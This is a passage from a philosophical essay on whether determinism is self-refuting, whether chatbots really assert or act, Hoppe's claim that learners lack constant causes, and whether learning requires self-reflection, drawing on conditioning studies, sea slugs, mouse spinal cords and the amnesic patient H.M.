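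A mechanist could reply that "I am unconscious" is just as paradoxical, and yet people do lose consciousness. Malcolm answers that he is the only person who cannot truthfully say that Malcolm is unconscious. But nobody can consistently assert the mechanist thesis, or even assert that it may be true, since that would be an assertion too. A mechanist could avoid this inconsistency only by holding that the thesis is true of everyone but himself. Malcolm regards this as a form of solipsism, the view that one's own mind is the only one, and it would also mean that the laws of the neural theory were not universal.

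Malcolm is right about the difference, but that difference does not count against the truth of the thesis. Nobody can truthfully assert "No one ever asserts anything" either, but that sentence would still have been true if life on earth had never got beyond bacteria and there were no life elsewhere.

The second paradox concerns grounds. Saying something for a reason involves saying it intentionally. If nobody has intentions, something may cause a mechanist to utter the words "mechanism is true", but he cannot be asserting the thesis on rational grounds, even if excellent grounds for it exist. The two paradoxes correspond to Tommy's two beliefs. In the first, asserting the thesis would make it false, and in the second, the truth of the thesis would leave the asserter without justification.

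Some philosophers have suggested that if mechanism is true, people should replace words such as "deliberately" and "by mistake" with a more scientific vocabulary. Malcolm thinks they underestimate the problem, and writes that the mechanist's motto should be "One cannot speak, therefore one must be silent." If he is right about what follows from mechanism, no sound or mark means anything, so there are no concepts to replace.

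Malcolm still grants that none of this shows that the thesis is false. It seems to him that if there is a complete neural theory, scientists ought to be able to confirm it, although nobody could announce the result without falling into both paradoxes. He calls this a harsh and perhaps insoluble antinomy, a conflict between two conclusions that both seem well supported.

Malcolm had reason to be cautious here. If asserting is incompatible with the mechanist thesis, then the fact that people assert things, including the thesis itself, seems to show that the thesis is false. But a mechanist who accepted all of Malcolm's premises could reply that people only seem to assert things. Few mechanists would want to say that. They would much rather reject the premise that a complete physical explanation of a movement leaves no room for an intention, which Malcolm admitted he had not proved. Without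 that premise both paradoxes disappear, because a woman could have a brain that neuroscientists can fully explain and still mean what she says and have grounds for it.

### Churchland and the vital spirit

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, had his own version of the second paradox, which drew on the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. In 1972 he wrote that physical determinism, if true, "is not arguable", because it has to explain even the beliefs we seem to base on arguments as effects of purely physical conditions. The neurophysiologist John Eccles, with whom Popper wrote *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), held that people who deny free will presuppose it in doing so. If determinism were true, he thought, reasoning in its favour would be "merely the automatic response of a nervous system" built by genes and shaped by conditioning.

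Patricia Churchland answered them in the journal *Mind* in 1981. Smith's *Two Recent Self-Referential Arguments* reports her objection that determinism implies that people's reasoning has causes, not that they don't reason. She compared the argument with one that might be given by a vitalist, someone who believes that living things contain a non-physical vital spirit. Suppose a vitalist says to a critic, "You claim there is no vital spirit. But if there were none, you would be dead, and the dead don't argue." The vitalist has assumed that nothing can live without a vital spirit, which is what the critic denies. Eccles similarly assumes that nothing can reason if physical causes fully determine what it does.

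Smith objects that the comparison shows that the vitalist relied on an undefended premise, but not that every argument of this type is bad. Someone who asserts that nothing exists, for example, does refute herself. Smith also objects to Churchland's suggestion that her opponents must believe in uncaused actions. They can accept that a free action has causes, as long as those causes do not guarantee it. Both objections are fair, but, as Smith recognises, they do not help Eccles, who still has to explain why a process with sufficient physical causes cannot be reasoning.

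Popper replied to Churchland in *Mind* in 1983 under her title, "Is Determinism Self-Refuting?". The answer depends partly on what the words mean. Chevarie-Cossette notes that both used "self-refuting" for a proposition that contradicts itself by applying to itself, and that Popper used "physical determinism" to mean physicalism, roughly the view that everything is physical. Physicalism is not self-refuting in that sense. Popper had made a different objection in 1972, that if the theory were true, no one's belief in it could be due to the arguments for it.

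Given this distinction, Popper cannot be accused of trying to disprove a theory about the physical world by logic alone, but he is still open to the comparison with vitalism. A belief with purely physical causes is independent of arguments only if following an argument is not a physical process, and Popper's opponents think it is one.

Churchland's comparison defeats Eccles and Popper's argument by showing that they had not established their premise, but it doesn't show that the premise is false. We know the vitalist's premise is false because biologists can now explain in great detail how organisms grow and reproduce without any vital spirit, but nobody can yet explain in similar detail how a brain weighs reasons.

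### Arguing without assuming the conclusion

By the 1970s philosophers on both sides were accusing each other of assuming what they were supposed to prove. Knaster (1986), in *How the Self-Defeating Argument Against Determinism Defeats Itself*, lists well over a dozen contributions to the debate. One of the most discussed was James Jordan's "Determinism's Dilemma" (1969). Jordan argued, much as Lewis had, that if earlier conditions settle what people believe and what they accept as good evidence, nothing ties their beliefs to the truth. The determinist would therefore be unable to know that determinism, or anything else, is true.

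Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of science, replied that such arguments confuse causing a belief with forcing it on someone. He argued that the decisive cause of a person's belief may be her awareness of the evidence, and that if nothing had caused the belief, she would have no more reason to trust it than one picked at random. Jordan also rejected the comparison between people and calculators because engineers build calculators to meet standards of correctness. But evolution may have done something similar for brains.

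Boyle, Grisez and Tollefsen (1972), in *Determinism, Freedom, and Self-Referential Arguments*, reject determinism but agree that Jordan begged the question against it, and they offer an argument meant to avoid that mistake. They define determinism as any theory on which people are always wrong to believe that they freely choose between alternatives. Most people sometimes feel that it is up to them which of two things they do. A determinist has to persuade them that this feeling is misleading, and she does so by pointing out that it is simpler to explain human actions in the same way as other natural events. She relies on the rule that we should not complicate our explanations unnecessarily. People can break this rule, and if she calls them irrational for doing so, she relies on a more general rule, that people ought to use the means their ends require.

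Boyle and colleagues allow the determinist to explain these rules in her own terms, perhaps as expressions of emotion or as part of an organism's equipment for survival. But on her view, they argue, earlier conditions produced both her statement that people ought to accept determinism and her opponent's statement that they ought to reject it. Nothing in her theory gives the first "ought" more authority than the second. If she insists that people really ought to agree with her, she is appealing to a rule that they can either follow or ignore. Something must explain whether they follow it, and Boyle and colleagues say it must be free choice, because causal determination would leave no genuine rule.

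This is more careful than Jordan's argument, but it probably assumes the same thing at a later stage. Suppose a bookkeeper adding up a column of figures carries the tens on Monday, but on Friday is so tired that she forgets. Her tiredness may completely explain the difference, but she still ought to have carried the tens on Friday. Both totals have causes, but only Monday's is right. A determinist can say the same about two people who disagree over determinism. Both opinions have causes, but perhaps only one is a response to the evidence.

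Boyle and colleagues expect this reply and answer that the determinist's opponent will also claim to have the better evidence. The determinist will then have to explain what "better" means, and her explanation will meet the same challenge again. But a believer in free choice who claims to have the better evidence also has to explain what "better" means, so the problem seems to apply to both of them.

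Smith also objects to the version in a later book by the same three philosophers. He says a determinist does not have to claim that belief in free choice breaks a rule of rationality. She can reject the belief because she thinks it is false, or because the arguments for it are weak.

Boyle and colleagues claim only that someone can make a free choice, not that anyone ever has. They explain the difference with the question "Are you awake, dear?" Someone who answers "No" may still be asleep, because people talk in their sleep. But "No" is a false answer to "Can you respond when I ask whether you are awake?", since it is itself a response. An utterance can therefore prove that the speaker is able to make it without proving what state the speaker is in. Boyle and colleagues think earlier philosophers overlooked this and so tried to prove more from the determinist's own words than those words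 support.

### Theories we could have no reason to believe

A dispute about a different theory has renewed interest in the second paradox. Bart Streumer defends an error theory that says there are no normative properties, and hence no reasons to believe anything. An obvious objection is that there would then be no reason to believe the error theory. Streumer replies that this follows only if the theory is true, so someone who rejects the theory cannot conclude on this basis that there are no reasons to believe it.

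Chevarie-Cossette thinks this reply fails once we know that the theory would leave us without reasons. Any reason to believe the theory could then exist only if the theory were false, so that reason would be misleading. He compares this to being told to unscrew a slotted screw when you know you will get either a crosshead screwdriver or none. A simpler case is the claim "I am a plant." If I were a plant, I would have no reasons to believe anything, so I can have no reason to believe that I am one. This does not prove that I am not a plant, but it would be unreasonable for me to think that I am.

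One might object that a misleading reason is still a reason. Suppose a newspaper headline reports that part of London is flooded, but a very reliable weather service then reports sunshine there. Perhaps the headline still gives some support to the belief that it is raining, though not enough. Chevarie-Cossette is willing to say "insufficient reason" instead of "no reason". This changes little, because with the error theory we know in advance that no further reason could ever be sufficient.

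If this is right, the general strategy behind Malcolm's second paradox is sound. We should not believe a theory if we know that its truth would deprive us of reasons to believe it, but we do have to know this. In Streumer's case we know it because the theory itself denies that there are reasons. The mechanist thesis does not mention reasons, so Malcolm needs his unproved premise to conclude from it that nobody has any. Chevarie-Cossette's principle makes the paradox stronger if that premise is true, but does not support the premise.

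The arguments from Epicurus to Boyle and colleagues therefore do not refute physical causation. They show the more modest point that asserting and arguing are things people do, so anyone who really argues also acts.

### Does a chatbot that produces an argument thereby argue?

Something that produces an argument does not necessarily act. A textbook may contain a proof that there are infinitely many primes, but the author was arguing, not the book. Chatbots are a harder case because nobody wrote the sentences they produce. Suppose a chatbot outputs "I never assert anything". If this is an assertion, it is false, and the chatbot has committed a performative contradiction. If it is not an assertion, there is no act for the content to conflict with. So we would need to know whether the chatbot asserts things before we could find a contradiction.

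In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti (2026) uses Habermas's theory to argue that chatbots are not communicative agents. According to Habermas, someone who tells you something claims that it is true, that it is appropriate for her to say it, and that she means it. Suppose a neighbour warns you that the bridge is closed. She may have seen the barrier, and it is appropriate for her to tell you because she is your neighbour. If she then drives towards the bridge, you will doubt that she meant it. Her claims depend on her relations to the physical world, to the society she shares with you, and to her own thoughts and feelings.

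Monti argues that a chatbot has none of these relations. Its statements about the world derive from statistical patterns in human-written texts. It is not a member of society alongside its users, and it has no inner states for its words to express sincerely. He adds that communicative agents can question the rules they follow. If developers ban certain words, a chatbot cannot use them, contest the ban or revise the rule. Monti would welcome chatbots that could show which of their sources influenced an answer, since users would then at least get an explanation. He still thinks the exchange would fall short of a conversation between equals. He calls such systems "linguistic machines", which perform like speakers without being communicative agents.

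How well a system can check its own statements depends partly on how it is built. A language model that can run a program and read the result can check some of its statements without relying on what people wrote before. Employees, like chatbots, often cannot revise the rules they work under, although they can object to them. A chatbot can also produce the words of an objection, and the important question is whether those words are connected with anything else it does. The claim that chatbots have no inner states is open to dispute, but we usually judge people's sincerity by whether their conduct fits their words, and we could apply that check to a machine without first deciding whether it is conscious.

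Monti's conclusion also leaves open whether chatbots act. If they are not communicative agents, it follows only that they do not argue in Habermas's full sense, which requires the participants in a conversation to be able to recognise one another as responsible persons. A dog would fail that test, but it may well be acting for a reason when it runs to the back door because the front door is shut.

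Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, approaches the question through responsibility. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when something goes wrong and nobody can fairly be held responsible. In an early example, a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor control what the lift had learned to do.

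Löhr thinks that chatbots create a more personal kind of gap. He imagines a future assistant, Alexa 2.0, telling a user in Amsterdam that a film starts at 8 pm, which is the start time in Hong Kong. A person who made this mistake would owe the user an apology, because when we assert something, we commit ourselves to its truth, and we owe that commitment to the person we are talking to. Alexa apologises and promises to be more careful, but it is unclear who now has an obligation to the user. Several philosophers assign it to the people or companies behind the chatbot. Löhr objects that we cannot make sense of the conversation unless we attribute the commitments to the chatbot itself.

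Löhr therefore faces a dilemma. Either chatbots do not really speak, and we have no words for what they do, or they do speak, and we must broaden our idea of responsibility to include them. He prefers to broaden it, because words such as "promise" and "assert" are the only ones we have for describing these exchanges.

A shortage of words is weak evidence, however. People say that a clock tells the time without thinking that a slow clock has broken a commitment. Similarly, Malcolm noticed that if a sleeping man's hand moves, we are as ready to say "He moved his hand" as "His hand moved", although nobody supposes that he did it on purpose. Löhr may be right that people will find it useful to hold chatbots to what they output. But the usefulness of this practice would not show that chatbots assert anything, and users may prefer the older practice if companies can avoid blame by passing it to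 their products.

A better case for artificial agents would rely less on what they say. The case is easy to make under the broad definition of Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who count anything that starts a change in its environment as an agent and accept that this includes earthquakes. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier (2023) objects that "agent" then means no more than "cause". In her narrower sense, some things are up to an agent, as it is up to a person whether to cross the road. She argues that chatbots do not produce meaningful text by themselves, because a user has to write suitable prompts and correct the results. The user and the chatbot together form a "collaborative agent", in which the user supervises. This argument weakens as systems need less supervision, and van Lier expects that some may soon qualify as agents on their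 own.

Her most interesting example is the self-driving laboratory, in which an AI system proposes hypotheses about chemistry or materials, designs experiments to test them and has a robot carry them out. No person decides which experiment comes next, which is a reason to think the choice is up to the system. But the robot's equipment limits what the system can try, and its designers have often fixed how it comes up with hypotheses. Van Lier leaves open whether this is real autonomy or just automation at a higher level, and suggests that autonomy may come in degrees.

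The limits alone do not seem decisive, since human chemists also work with the equipment they have and mostly use methods they were taught. How the system moves from one experiment to the next matters more. If a surprising result leads it to drop a hypothesis and try something else, that is better evidence of agency than a well-written paragraph explaining why the hypothesis was wrong, because a laboratory working through a fixed list of experiments could print the same paragraph.

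## Does arguing presuppose the ability to learn?

People usually argue to change somebody's mind, which would be pointless if minds could not change. The German economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe believes that this observation rules out causal explanations of anything people do on purpose. Malcolm and Hoppe both try to catch their opponents in a performative contradiction, but Hoppe wants them to admit that they can learn. If his argument works, no experimenter could find constant causes behind a person's reasoned answers.

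### Hoppe's argument

Hoppe had planned to compare the statistical methods that social scientists use to look for causes. During the work he came to believe that none of these methods could find causes, and he set out to prove it in *Critique of causal-scientific social research* (1983). The book is the published version of his 1981 postdoctoral thesis at Frankfurt, according to *Hoppe's Habilitation Thesis* (2025), a page on his website.

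Hoppe follows the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, who held that the principles of economics, like those of logic, need no testing. In *Economic Science and the Austrian Method*, Hoppe (1995) gives the example of a voluntary exchange of goods, in which each person must expect to gain. He thinks this follows from what an exchange is, so no survey could refute it. But in his view Mises never gave a conclusive reason why economists can't also study actions as physicists study falling bodies, and he tries to supply one in the 1983 book.

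The book criticizes the use of equations such as Y = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + e as laws. Y might be the hours people work, X₁ their wage and X₂ their age. A researcher calculates the constants a, b₁ and b₂ from a set of data, and e is the remaining error. Hoppe accepts such an equation as a summary of those data but objects to treating it as a law. Suppose a second survey gives very different constants. A researcher who says this refutes the first equation is assuming that the same causes always have the same effects, since otherwise the two surveys would merely record two different facts. Hoppe calls this assumption the principle of constancy. Experience can't refute it, because an unexpected effect may always have a cause nobody has noticed, and experience can't prove it either. He concludes, following Kant, that it is a rule the mind brings to the world, and he argues that people cannot consistently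 apply it to themselves.

His own summary has three steps, but the last contains two claims that are easier to test separately:

1. People can learn. Anyone who argues that they cannot is claiming to have learned that nobody learns.
2. Someone who can learn does not know now what they will know later, or how they will act on it.
3. If people's knowledge and actions had constant causes, it would be possible to predict them.
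4. So people's knowledge and actions have no constant causes.

Hoppe applies this to other people as well as to oneself. If Anna and Ben are arguing, Anna can't predict what Ben will think tomorrow, because that may depend on something she discovers tonight and tells him. Ben can't predict what Anna will think for the same reason. Hoppe says that even if all members of a society connected their brains, so that everyone always knew what everyone else knew, they still could not predict their future knowledge.

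Hoppe also reaches the conclusion by considering failed predictions. When a prediction fails, a scientist assumes that the objects behaved as they always do and that she made the mistake. Her beliefs about the objects must therefore be able to change while their behaviour stays constant. Hoppe infers that natural science is possible only because scientists do not regard their own thoughts as subject to laws they could discover.

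Hoppe doesn't claim that the resulting freedom is real, however. A god, or a scientist far more intelligent than any human, might be able to name constant causes for every thought and action. He grants that our freedom may be an illusion from that point of view, but he considers it one that humans cannot do without. He adds in a note that a god who could learn would have the same illusion.

### Popper on future knowledge

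Hoppe took the claim about future knowledge from Popper, whose dispute with Churchland concerned a different argument. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper opposed the belief that scientific laws allow us to predict the course of history. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* explains his reasoning. The growth of knowledge influences history, and no rational method can predict that growth, so none can predict history. Popper argued that knowledge is unpredictable in this way because if we could predict a future discovery, we would already have made it. Anyone who in 1890 had predicted the exact content of the theory of relativity would have discovered it that year.

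The Mises Wire article objects that this is true only because of how Popper uses "future knowledge", which for him means things that people will know and that nobody knows now. This definition guarantees that nobody knows any of them now, but not that there are any. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor is right about such questions, but he hasn't shown that the exam contains any. The author expects people to make unforeseen discoveries, but bases this on the history of science, since logic alone doesn't guarantee it.

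Popper did not regard the short argument as a proof. According to the blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he published the proof in 1982 in *The Open Universe* and described it as showing that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Hoppe quotes Popper's explanation that such a prediction always comes too late. For example, suppose a computer working out the millionth prime also tries to predict what it will print. Unless it has a shortcut, it must finish the calculation to make the prediction, and by then it already has the result.

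Popper's mention of calculating machines weakens Hoppe's case. Fixed rules determine everything an ordinary computer prints, and if it is calculating a prime, a faster computer could print that prime first. So even if no system can predict its own results, those results may still have constant causes. Popper evidently thought that this unpredictability implied more, since he gave *The Open Universe* the subtitle *An Argument for Indeterminism*, but Hoppe would need a further premise to conclude that the results have no constant causes.

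### Must an arguer be able to learn?

The Mises Institute's *In Defense of Extreme Rationalism*, another of Hoppe's essays, contains the slogan "One cannot argue that one cannot argue." This is plainly right, but Hoppe also has to show that arguing involves learning. He tries to do so in the Mises Institute's *On Certainty and Uncertainty*. He argues there that someone who puts forward a thesis assumes that others may learn from it, and if he waits for their replies, he assumes that he may learn from them too. If he already knew every argument and every reply, he would have no reason to start arguing.

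A person can argue without expecting a reply. A barrister reading out her closing speech may have no intention of changing her mind, and only the jury has to be able to learn from it. A person may even be able to say truthfully that he can't learn. Suppose a visitor questions a man whose brain injury prevents him from forming new memories. The man reads about his condition in his notes and explains it to the visitor, and ten minutes later he has forgotten both the notes and the visitor. Hoppe could reply that the man must at least have understood the visitor's question, which was new to him. But then "learning" means only taking in what somebody says, and learning in the ordinary sense involves a lasting change.

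Presupposing something also doesn't make it true. A passenger who runs for a train presupposes that it hasn't left, but it may have. Hoppe's case is stronger in one respect, because a person who came to believe through argument that nobody learns would be a counterexample to that belief. But people often assert things they did not come to believe through argument.

Plenty of ordinary evidence shows that people learn, but Hoppe seems able to establish rather little about it from the act of arguing alone. A person who seriously submits a claim to discussion has to treat her own opinion as open to correction.

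### Unpredictable and uncaused

Learners may not know what they will know later, but other people can sometimes predict it. A teacher who has written tomorrow's lesson can predict fairly confidently that a pupil who doesn't yet know that 91 is 7 × 13 will learn it. Hoppe would answer, as he does about Anna and Ben, that the teacher may learn something tonight and teach a different lesson. That makes the prediction fallible, but so are predictions about eclipses. His answer also works only if what the observer learns can reach the person observed, and Anna's discovery can't change Ben's mind if she keeps it to herself. Perhaps a whole society can't predict all its own future knowledge, but one member may still be able to predict some of another's.

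Hoppe later criticised a similar leap by the economist Ludwig Lachmann, who had argued that because people learn, nobody can know anything about their future actions. Hoppe objects in *On Certainty and Uncertainty* that this doesn't follow, since a person who can't predict everything he will do may still be able to predict some of it. He wants to allow only predictions about the logical form of actions, for example that people will always have goals and choose means to reach them. He says he can also be certain that anything he says in future, in English or in German, will have the structure of a proposition. But a friend who knows where he'll be speaking could probably guess which language he will use, and that is a prediction about content.

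The weakest part of the argument is the move from "nobody can predict it" to "it has no constant causes." Predicting an event requires knowing both the relevant law and the circumstances. A woman who knew exactly how her brain responds to evidence would still not know what she'll believe next week unless she also knew what evidence she would come across. Hoppe writes that if the principle of constancy applied to people, everyone would already know everything they will ever know. This would be true only of someone who already knew all the laws and circumstances.

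Hoppe may have overlooked this gap because of what he means by a cause. He says causality is a strategy the mind uses to find its way around, not something that exists in the world. So when he says actions have no causes, he means that we cannot consistently treat them as having any. This explains how he can deny that actions have causes and also allow that a god might find them. But it makes his conclusion a claim about which explanations people can consistently look for, not about how anyone's answers come about. Even this weaker claim is false if someone can state a constant rule of learning without contradicting herself.

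### A learner with a constant rule

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed such a rule for conditioning, the kind of learning Pavlov had studied. Take a dog that hears a metronome and is then fed. Let V stand for how strongly the ticking makes the dog expect food, from 0 for not at all to 1 for fully. In a simple version of the rule, V changes each time food follows the ticking:

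V_new = V + 0.3(1 − V)

The gap 1 − V is how far the dog's expectation fell short of what happened, and each feeding closes three tenths of it. If the dog starts with no expectation, the first three feedings go as follows.

| Feeding | V before | Gap (1 − V) | Change (0.3 × gap) | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.147 | 0.657 |

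If the ticking then comes without food, a 0 replaces the 1 in the formula, and V falls from 0.657 to about 0.46.

The dog has learned, because experience has lastingly changed how it responds to the ticking, but the rule has stayed the same. An observer who knows the starting value, the rule and whether food comes on each occasion can calculate every later value of V. After n feedings in a row, V is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, so it is 0.972 after ten. The dog can't make these predictions, if only because it doesn't know when food will come. Hoppe is therefore right that a learner may not know what it will later expect, but that expectation still has a constant cause. The number 0.3 is the sort of constant that he says nobody could find in a learner.

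Real dogs do not follow this equation exactly. For instance, a response that has died away often returns after a rest, which the equation does not account for. But Hoppe claims that constant causes of learning are logically impossible, so one consistent example refutes the claim, even if it is an imaginary dog or a computer program.

### What Hoppe means by learning

Hoppe could reply that he is writing about people who can argue, and that dogs can't. The example would then not count against his conclusion, but he would have to explain what arguing adds that makes a constant rule impossible.

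A better reply for him is that the dog does not learn in his sense. In *On Certainty and Uncertainty* he criticises economists who assume that people already know how often each kind of action occurs and make only random errors in their forecasts. He complains that this theory allows "no change, or only predictable change", and so no learning from success or failure. He thinks that learners distinguish success from failure, draw conclusions from the difference, and sometimes, like inventors, do things that nobody had listed as possible. The dog's V only moves between 0 and 1, and nothing in the equation could lead the dog to suspect that it gets fed only when a particular assistant is on duty.

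Learning in Hoppe's sense must require more than a difference between success and failure, because the gap 1 − V already reflects that difference in a minimal way. The larger the gap, the more the dog's expectation changes.

Perhaps a learner must be able to replace one hypothesis with another. Hoppe describes a researcher whose equation fails on new data. She might add a third variable, swap one variable for another, use the logarithm of a variable, or allow two variables to interact. A computer program could try all four changes on the new data and keep the equation with the smallest error. It would then be revising its hypotheses after a failure by following a fixed procedure.

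Hoppe could say that the program only chooses from a list a person gave it. But programmers can also write programs that build new formulas from symbols with no limit on length, so no finite list contains them all. Two copies of such a program, given the same data and starting state, would still arrive at the same formula, so a formula that nobody has thought of before can still be the result of a constant rule.

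A different proposal is that learners in the full sense must be able to examine their own beliefs. That would exclude the dog, but it might not exclude constant causes, since examining a belief might also follow a fixed rule.

Hoppe's conclusion would certainly hold if nothing that follows a constant rule counted as learning. But then learners would have no constant causes by definition, and his opening claim that everyone who argues can learn would lose its support. A person who argues has to assume that somebody could correct her, but not that her response to the correction follows no rule. Hoppe also remarks that nobody would argue if they knew all the replies in advance, but this does not show that the replies are undetermined. Nobody adds up a column of figures if they already know the total, yet the figures determine the total before anyone adds them.

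Hoppe also suggests that knowledge would be useless in a fully predictable world because it would make no difference to what happens. But a predictable action can still depend on what someone knows. If Malcolm's man knows that his hat has blown off the roof, an observer with the right law could predict that he will come down the ladder. The observer would make a different prediction if the man didn't know.

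### What an arguer has to assume

Mises Wire's *Human Ignorance Is an Unstable Basis for Liberty and Praxeology*, by a fellow admirer of Mises, also criticizes Hoppe's concession about a god's point of view. Mises thought that background and outside influences determine the human will. He kept the study of action separate from natural science only because nobody could yet connect the two, and he allowed that scientists might one day do so. Hoppe goes further, claiming that no scientific advance could ever allow people to regard their own actions as caused. The article objects that this still doesn't show that people act. If their freedom may be an illusion, Hoppe can say only that they have to see themselves as acting.

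The same article also denies that an action must be either caused or free. Its objection to uncaused actions, that they would be random and outside the person's control, resembles Grünbaum's objection to uncaused beliefs. It proposes that people cause their choices by their nature. It then argues that determinists refute themselves, an argument that could be answered with Churchland's reply to Eccles.

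López and Esfeld (2025), in *The Social Sciences and the A Priori*, defend Mises and Hoppe on weaker assumptions. They accept the natural sciences' picture of the world, including the idea that nature contains no purposes. But they argue that to identify something as an action, we have to take a normative stance towards it, that is, treat it as subject to standards and not merely as an event. This kind of defence doesn't seem to need Hoppe's claim that actions lack constant causes. It explains how we have to regard a movement to call it an action, but we could regard it that way and still be wrong about what produced it.

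A similar part of Hoppe's own argument remains. A person who is seriously arguing has to treat her answer as one that a good objection could change. Hoppe is probably right that no discovery about the brain would change this, since even a neuroscientist with a complete theory of her own brain would have to weigh the evidence for it. But the way she has to treat her answers while arguing isn't evidence about how she produces them. If the two systems that were asked whether 91 is prime had to seriously argue for their answer against someone who doubted it, both would have to treat "no" as open to correction, even though one divided and the other remembered.

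Hoppe suggests that social scientists who give up looking for causes can look for reasons instead, which he defines as the events that a person names as decisive for what he did, or would name if asked. He says historians can describe Einstein's motives for developing relativity this way, although nobody, including Einstein, could have predicted the theory. But this definition assumes that people can tell why they did something. A recaller who sincerely says "I divided" would count as having answered because of a division that never took place.

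## Must a system reflect on itself in order to learn?

A person who argues seriously has to treat her answer as open to correction, which may seem to require that she be able to examine it. The self-reflection criterion extends this requirement to all learners, so that a system learns in the full sense only if it can examine its own responses and beliefs.

Much depends on what "in the full sense" means. The criterion could be any of these claims:

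- Without reflection, a system cannot learn anything at all.
- Without reflection, a system cannot revise a belief because the belief was wrong.
- Without reflection, a system cannot know that it has learned something.

A dog owner might reject the claim that all learning requires self-reflection, be unsure about the one about wrong beliefs, and accept the one about knowing, so the three claims need separate evidence.

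### Slugs and spinal cords

The sea slug *Aplysia* is a good candidate for an animal that learns without reflecting, since its central nervous system has only about 20,000 nerve cells. When something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout near the gill, the animal pulls in both. Carew, Walters and Kandel (1981), in *Classical conditioning in a simple withdrawal reflex in Aplysia californica*, conditioned this reflex much as Pavlov had conditioned dogs to salivate. They touched the siphon lightly and then gave the tail an electric shock, and the slugs came to withdraw more strongly from the touch.

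Kandel (2012), in *The molecular biology of memory*, describes evidence that slugs learn to associate a particular touch with a shock, rather than just withdrawing more strongly from everything after being shocked. Slugs that felt a touch just before each shock later withdrew more strongly than slugs that received touches and shocks at separate times, only touches, or only shocks. When experimenters touched the same slug in two places, the siphon and a nearby ridge of tissue, and followed one of the touches with a shock, only the response to that touch grew.

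Kandel and his colleagues traced much of this change to particular nerve cells. A touch makes a sensory neuron fire, which excites a motor neuron that helps pull in the gill. A shock to the tail makes other neurons release serotonin, which causes the sensory neuron to produce a messenger molecule called cAMP. The cAMP makes the sensory neuron release more transmitter the next time it fires, so the same touch has a larger effect. Calcium enters the sensory neuron when it fires, and if serotonin arrives while the calcium level is still high, the neuron makes more cAMP and the connection strengthens more. A single training trial affects the reflex for minutes, while repeated trials with pauses between them affect it for days or weeks.

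This is learning by the definition used here, since experience has lastingly changed a response. Nothing in the process examines the response. The change happens in the same cells that produce the withdrawal, and Kandel concludes that simple memories like this need no neurons dedicated to storing them.

The spinal cords of mice can learn without any input from the brain, which leaves much less room for even rudimentary reflection than 20,000 neurons do. *Two inhibitory neuronal classes govern acquisition and recall of spinal sensorimotor adaptation* (Lavaud, Bichara and colleagues, 2024) reports this result from Aya Takeoka's research group, and *brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought*, from her institute, RIKEN, explains the set-up. The experimenters tested mice in pairs, with their hind legs dangling freely. Whenever one mouse's leg drooped too far, both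 mice received a shock, regardless of where the partner's leg was. Only the first mouse could therefore avoid the shocks by moving its leg. Within ten minutes, it was holding its leg up, while its partner had not learned to do so.

A day later the experimenters swapped the roles. The mice that had learned to hold their legs up kept doing so, although their position no longer controlled the shocks, so their spinal cords must have retained something. The group also tested six kinds of genetically altered mice, each with a different set of spinal neurons disabled. Without one group of neurons in the upper part of the cord, the legs never learned to avoid the shocks, but silencing the same neurons during the next day's test made no difference. Silencing another group, in the lower part of the cord, on the day after training made the cords behave as if they had never learned. Experiments on rats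 in *Learning about time within the spinal cord* had already shown that a spinal cord can learn from shocks to an extended leg after surgeons cut its connection with the brain.

To learn, the cord needs only a signal about the position of its leg, a signal about the shock, and connections that change when the two coincide. It doesn't need a signal about those connections or any assessment of what they do. A defender of the criterion could say that registering the position of its own leg is a kind of self-monitoring. But if this counts as reflection, so does the action of the float in a toilet cistern, which registers the water level that its own valve has produced, and the criterion would exclude very little.

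### H.M. and the mirror

Unlike slugs and spinal cords, people can report what they know about their own learning. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both temporal lobes from a man known as H.M. to treat his epilepsy. The seizures became much rarer, but from then on H.M. forgot events soon after they happened. He was a real-life version of the man with the notes, whose case was an objection to Hoppe's claim that anyone who argues can learn.

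The psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1962 that H.M. could nevertheless learn to draw while looking in a mirror. He had to trace a line between the two outlines of a star while seeing the star, the pencil and his hand only in reflection. The textbook *Introduction to Memory* says he practiced for 30 trials over three days. He became faster and made fewer errors, within each day and from one day to the next, yet each day the task seemed new to him. In a later study, he still had the skill after almost a year.

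Tsay, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning* that H.M. may have worked out deliberate strategies during each session and then forgotten them. Many researchers therefore went beyond the evidence when they concluded that people learn motor skills without conscious thought. When experimenters ask other people where they are aiming during a mirror-reversed task, deliberate re-aiming accounts for over 90% of the improvement. Stanley and Krakauer (2013) add in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* that H.M. received spoken instructions every time he did the task and could use them while he drew.

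Purely automatic learning would not easily explain H.M.'s success at mirror drawing. According to *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, automatic corrections hinder people in mirror-reversed tasks even after a few days of practice. H.M. is therefore a poor counterexample to the claim that all learning needs reflection, since nobody knows how much he reflected while drawing. The slugs and the spinal cords are much better counterexamples.

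H.M.'s case is more useful for the claim about knowing, because he learned to draw while looking in a mirror but did not know that he had learned it. Milner later recalled that he once seemed puzzled to have done so well on a task he had expected to be difficult.

H.M. could still have seen that he had improved, at least until he forgot again, if Milner had laid out his drawings in order. He would have been comparing his earlier responses with his later ones, so in a weak sense, knowing that one has learned requires reflection. But he would not have needed introspection, because his evidence would have been the drawings, which Milner could see just as well.

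### The coin that isn't there

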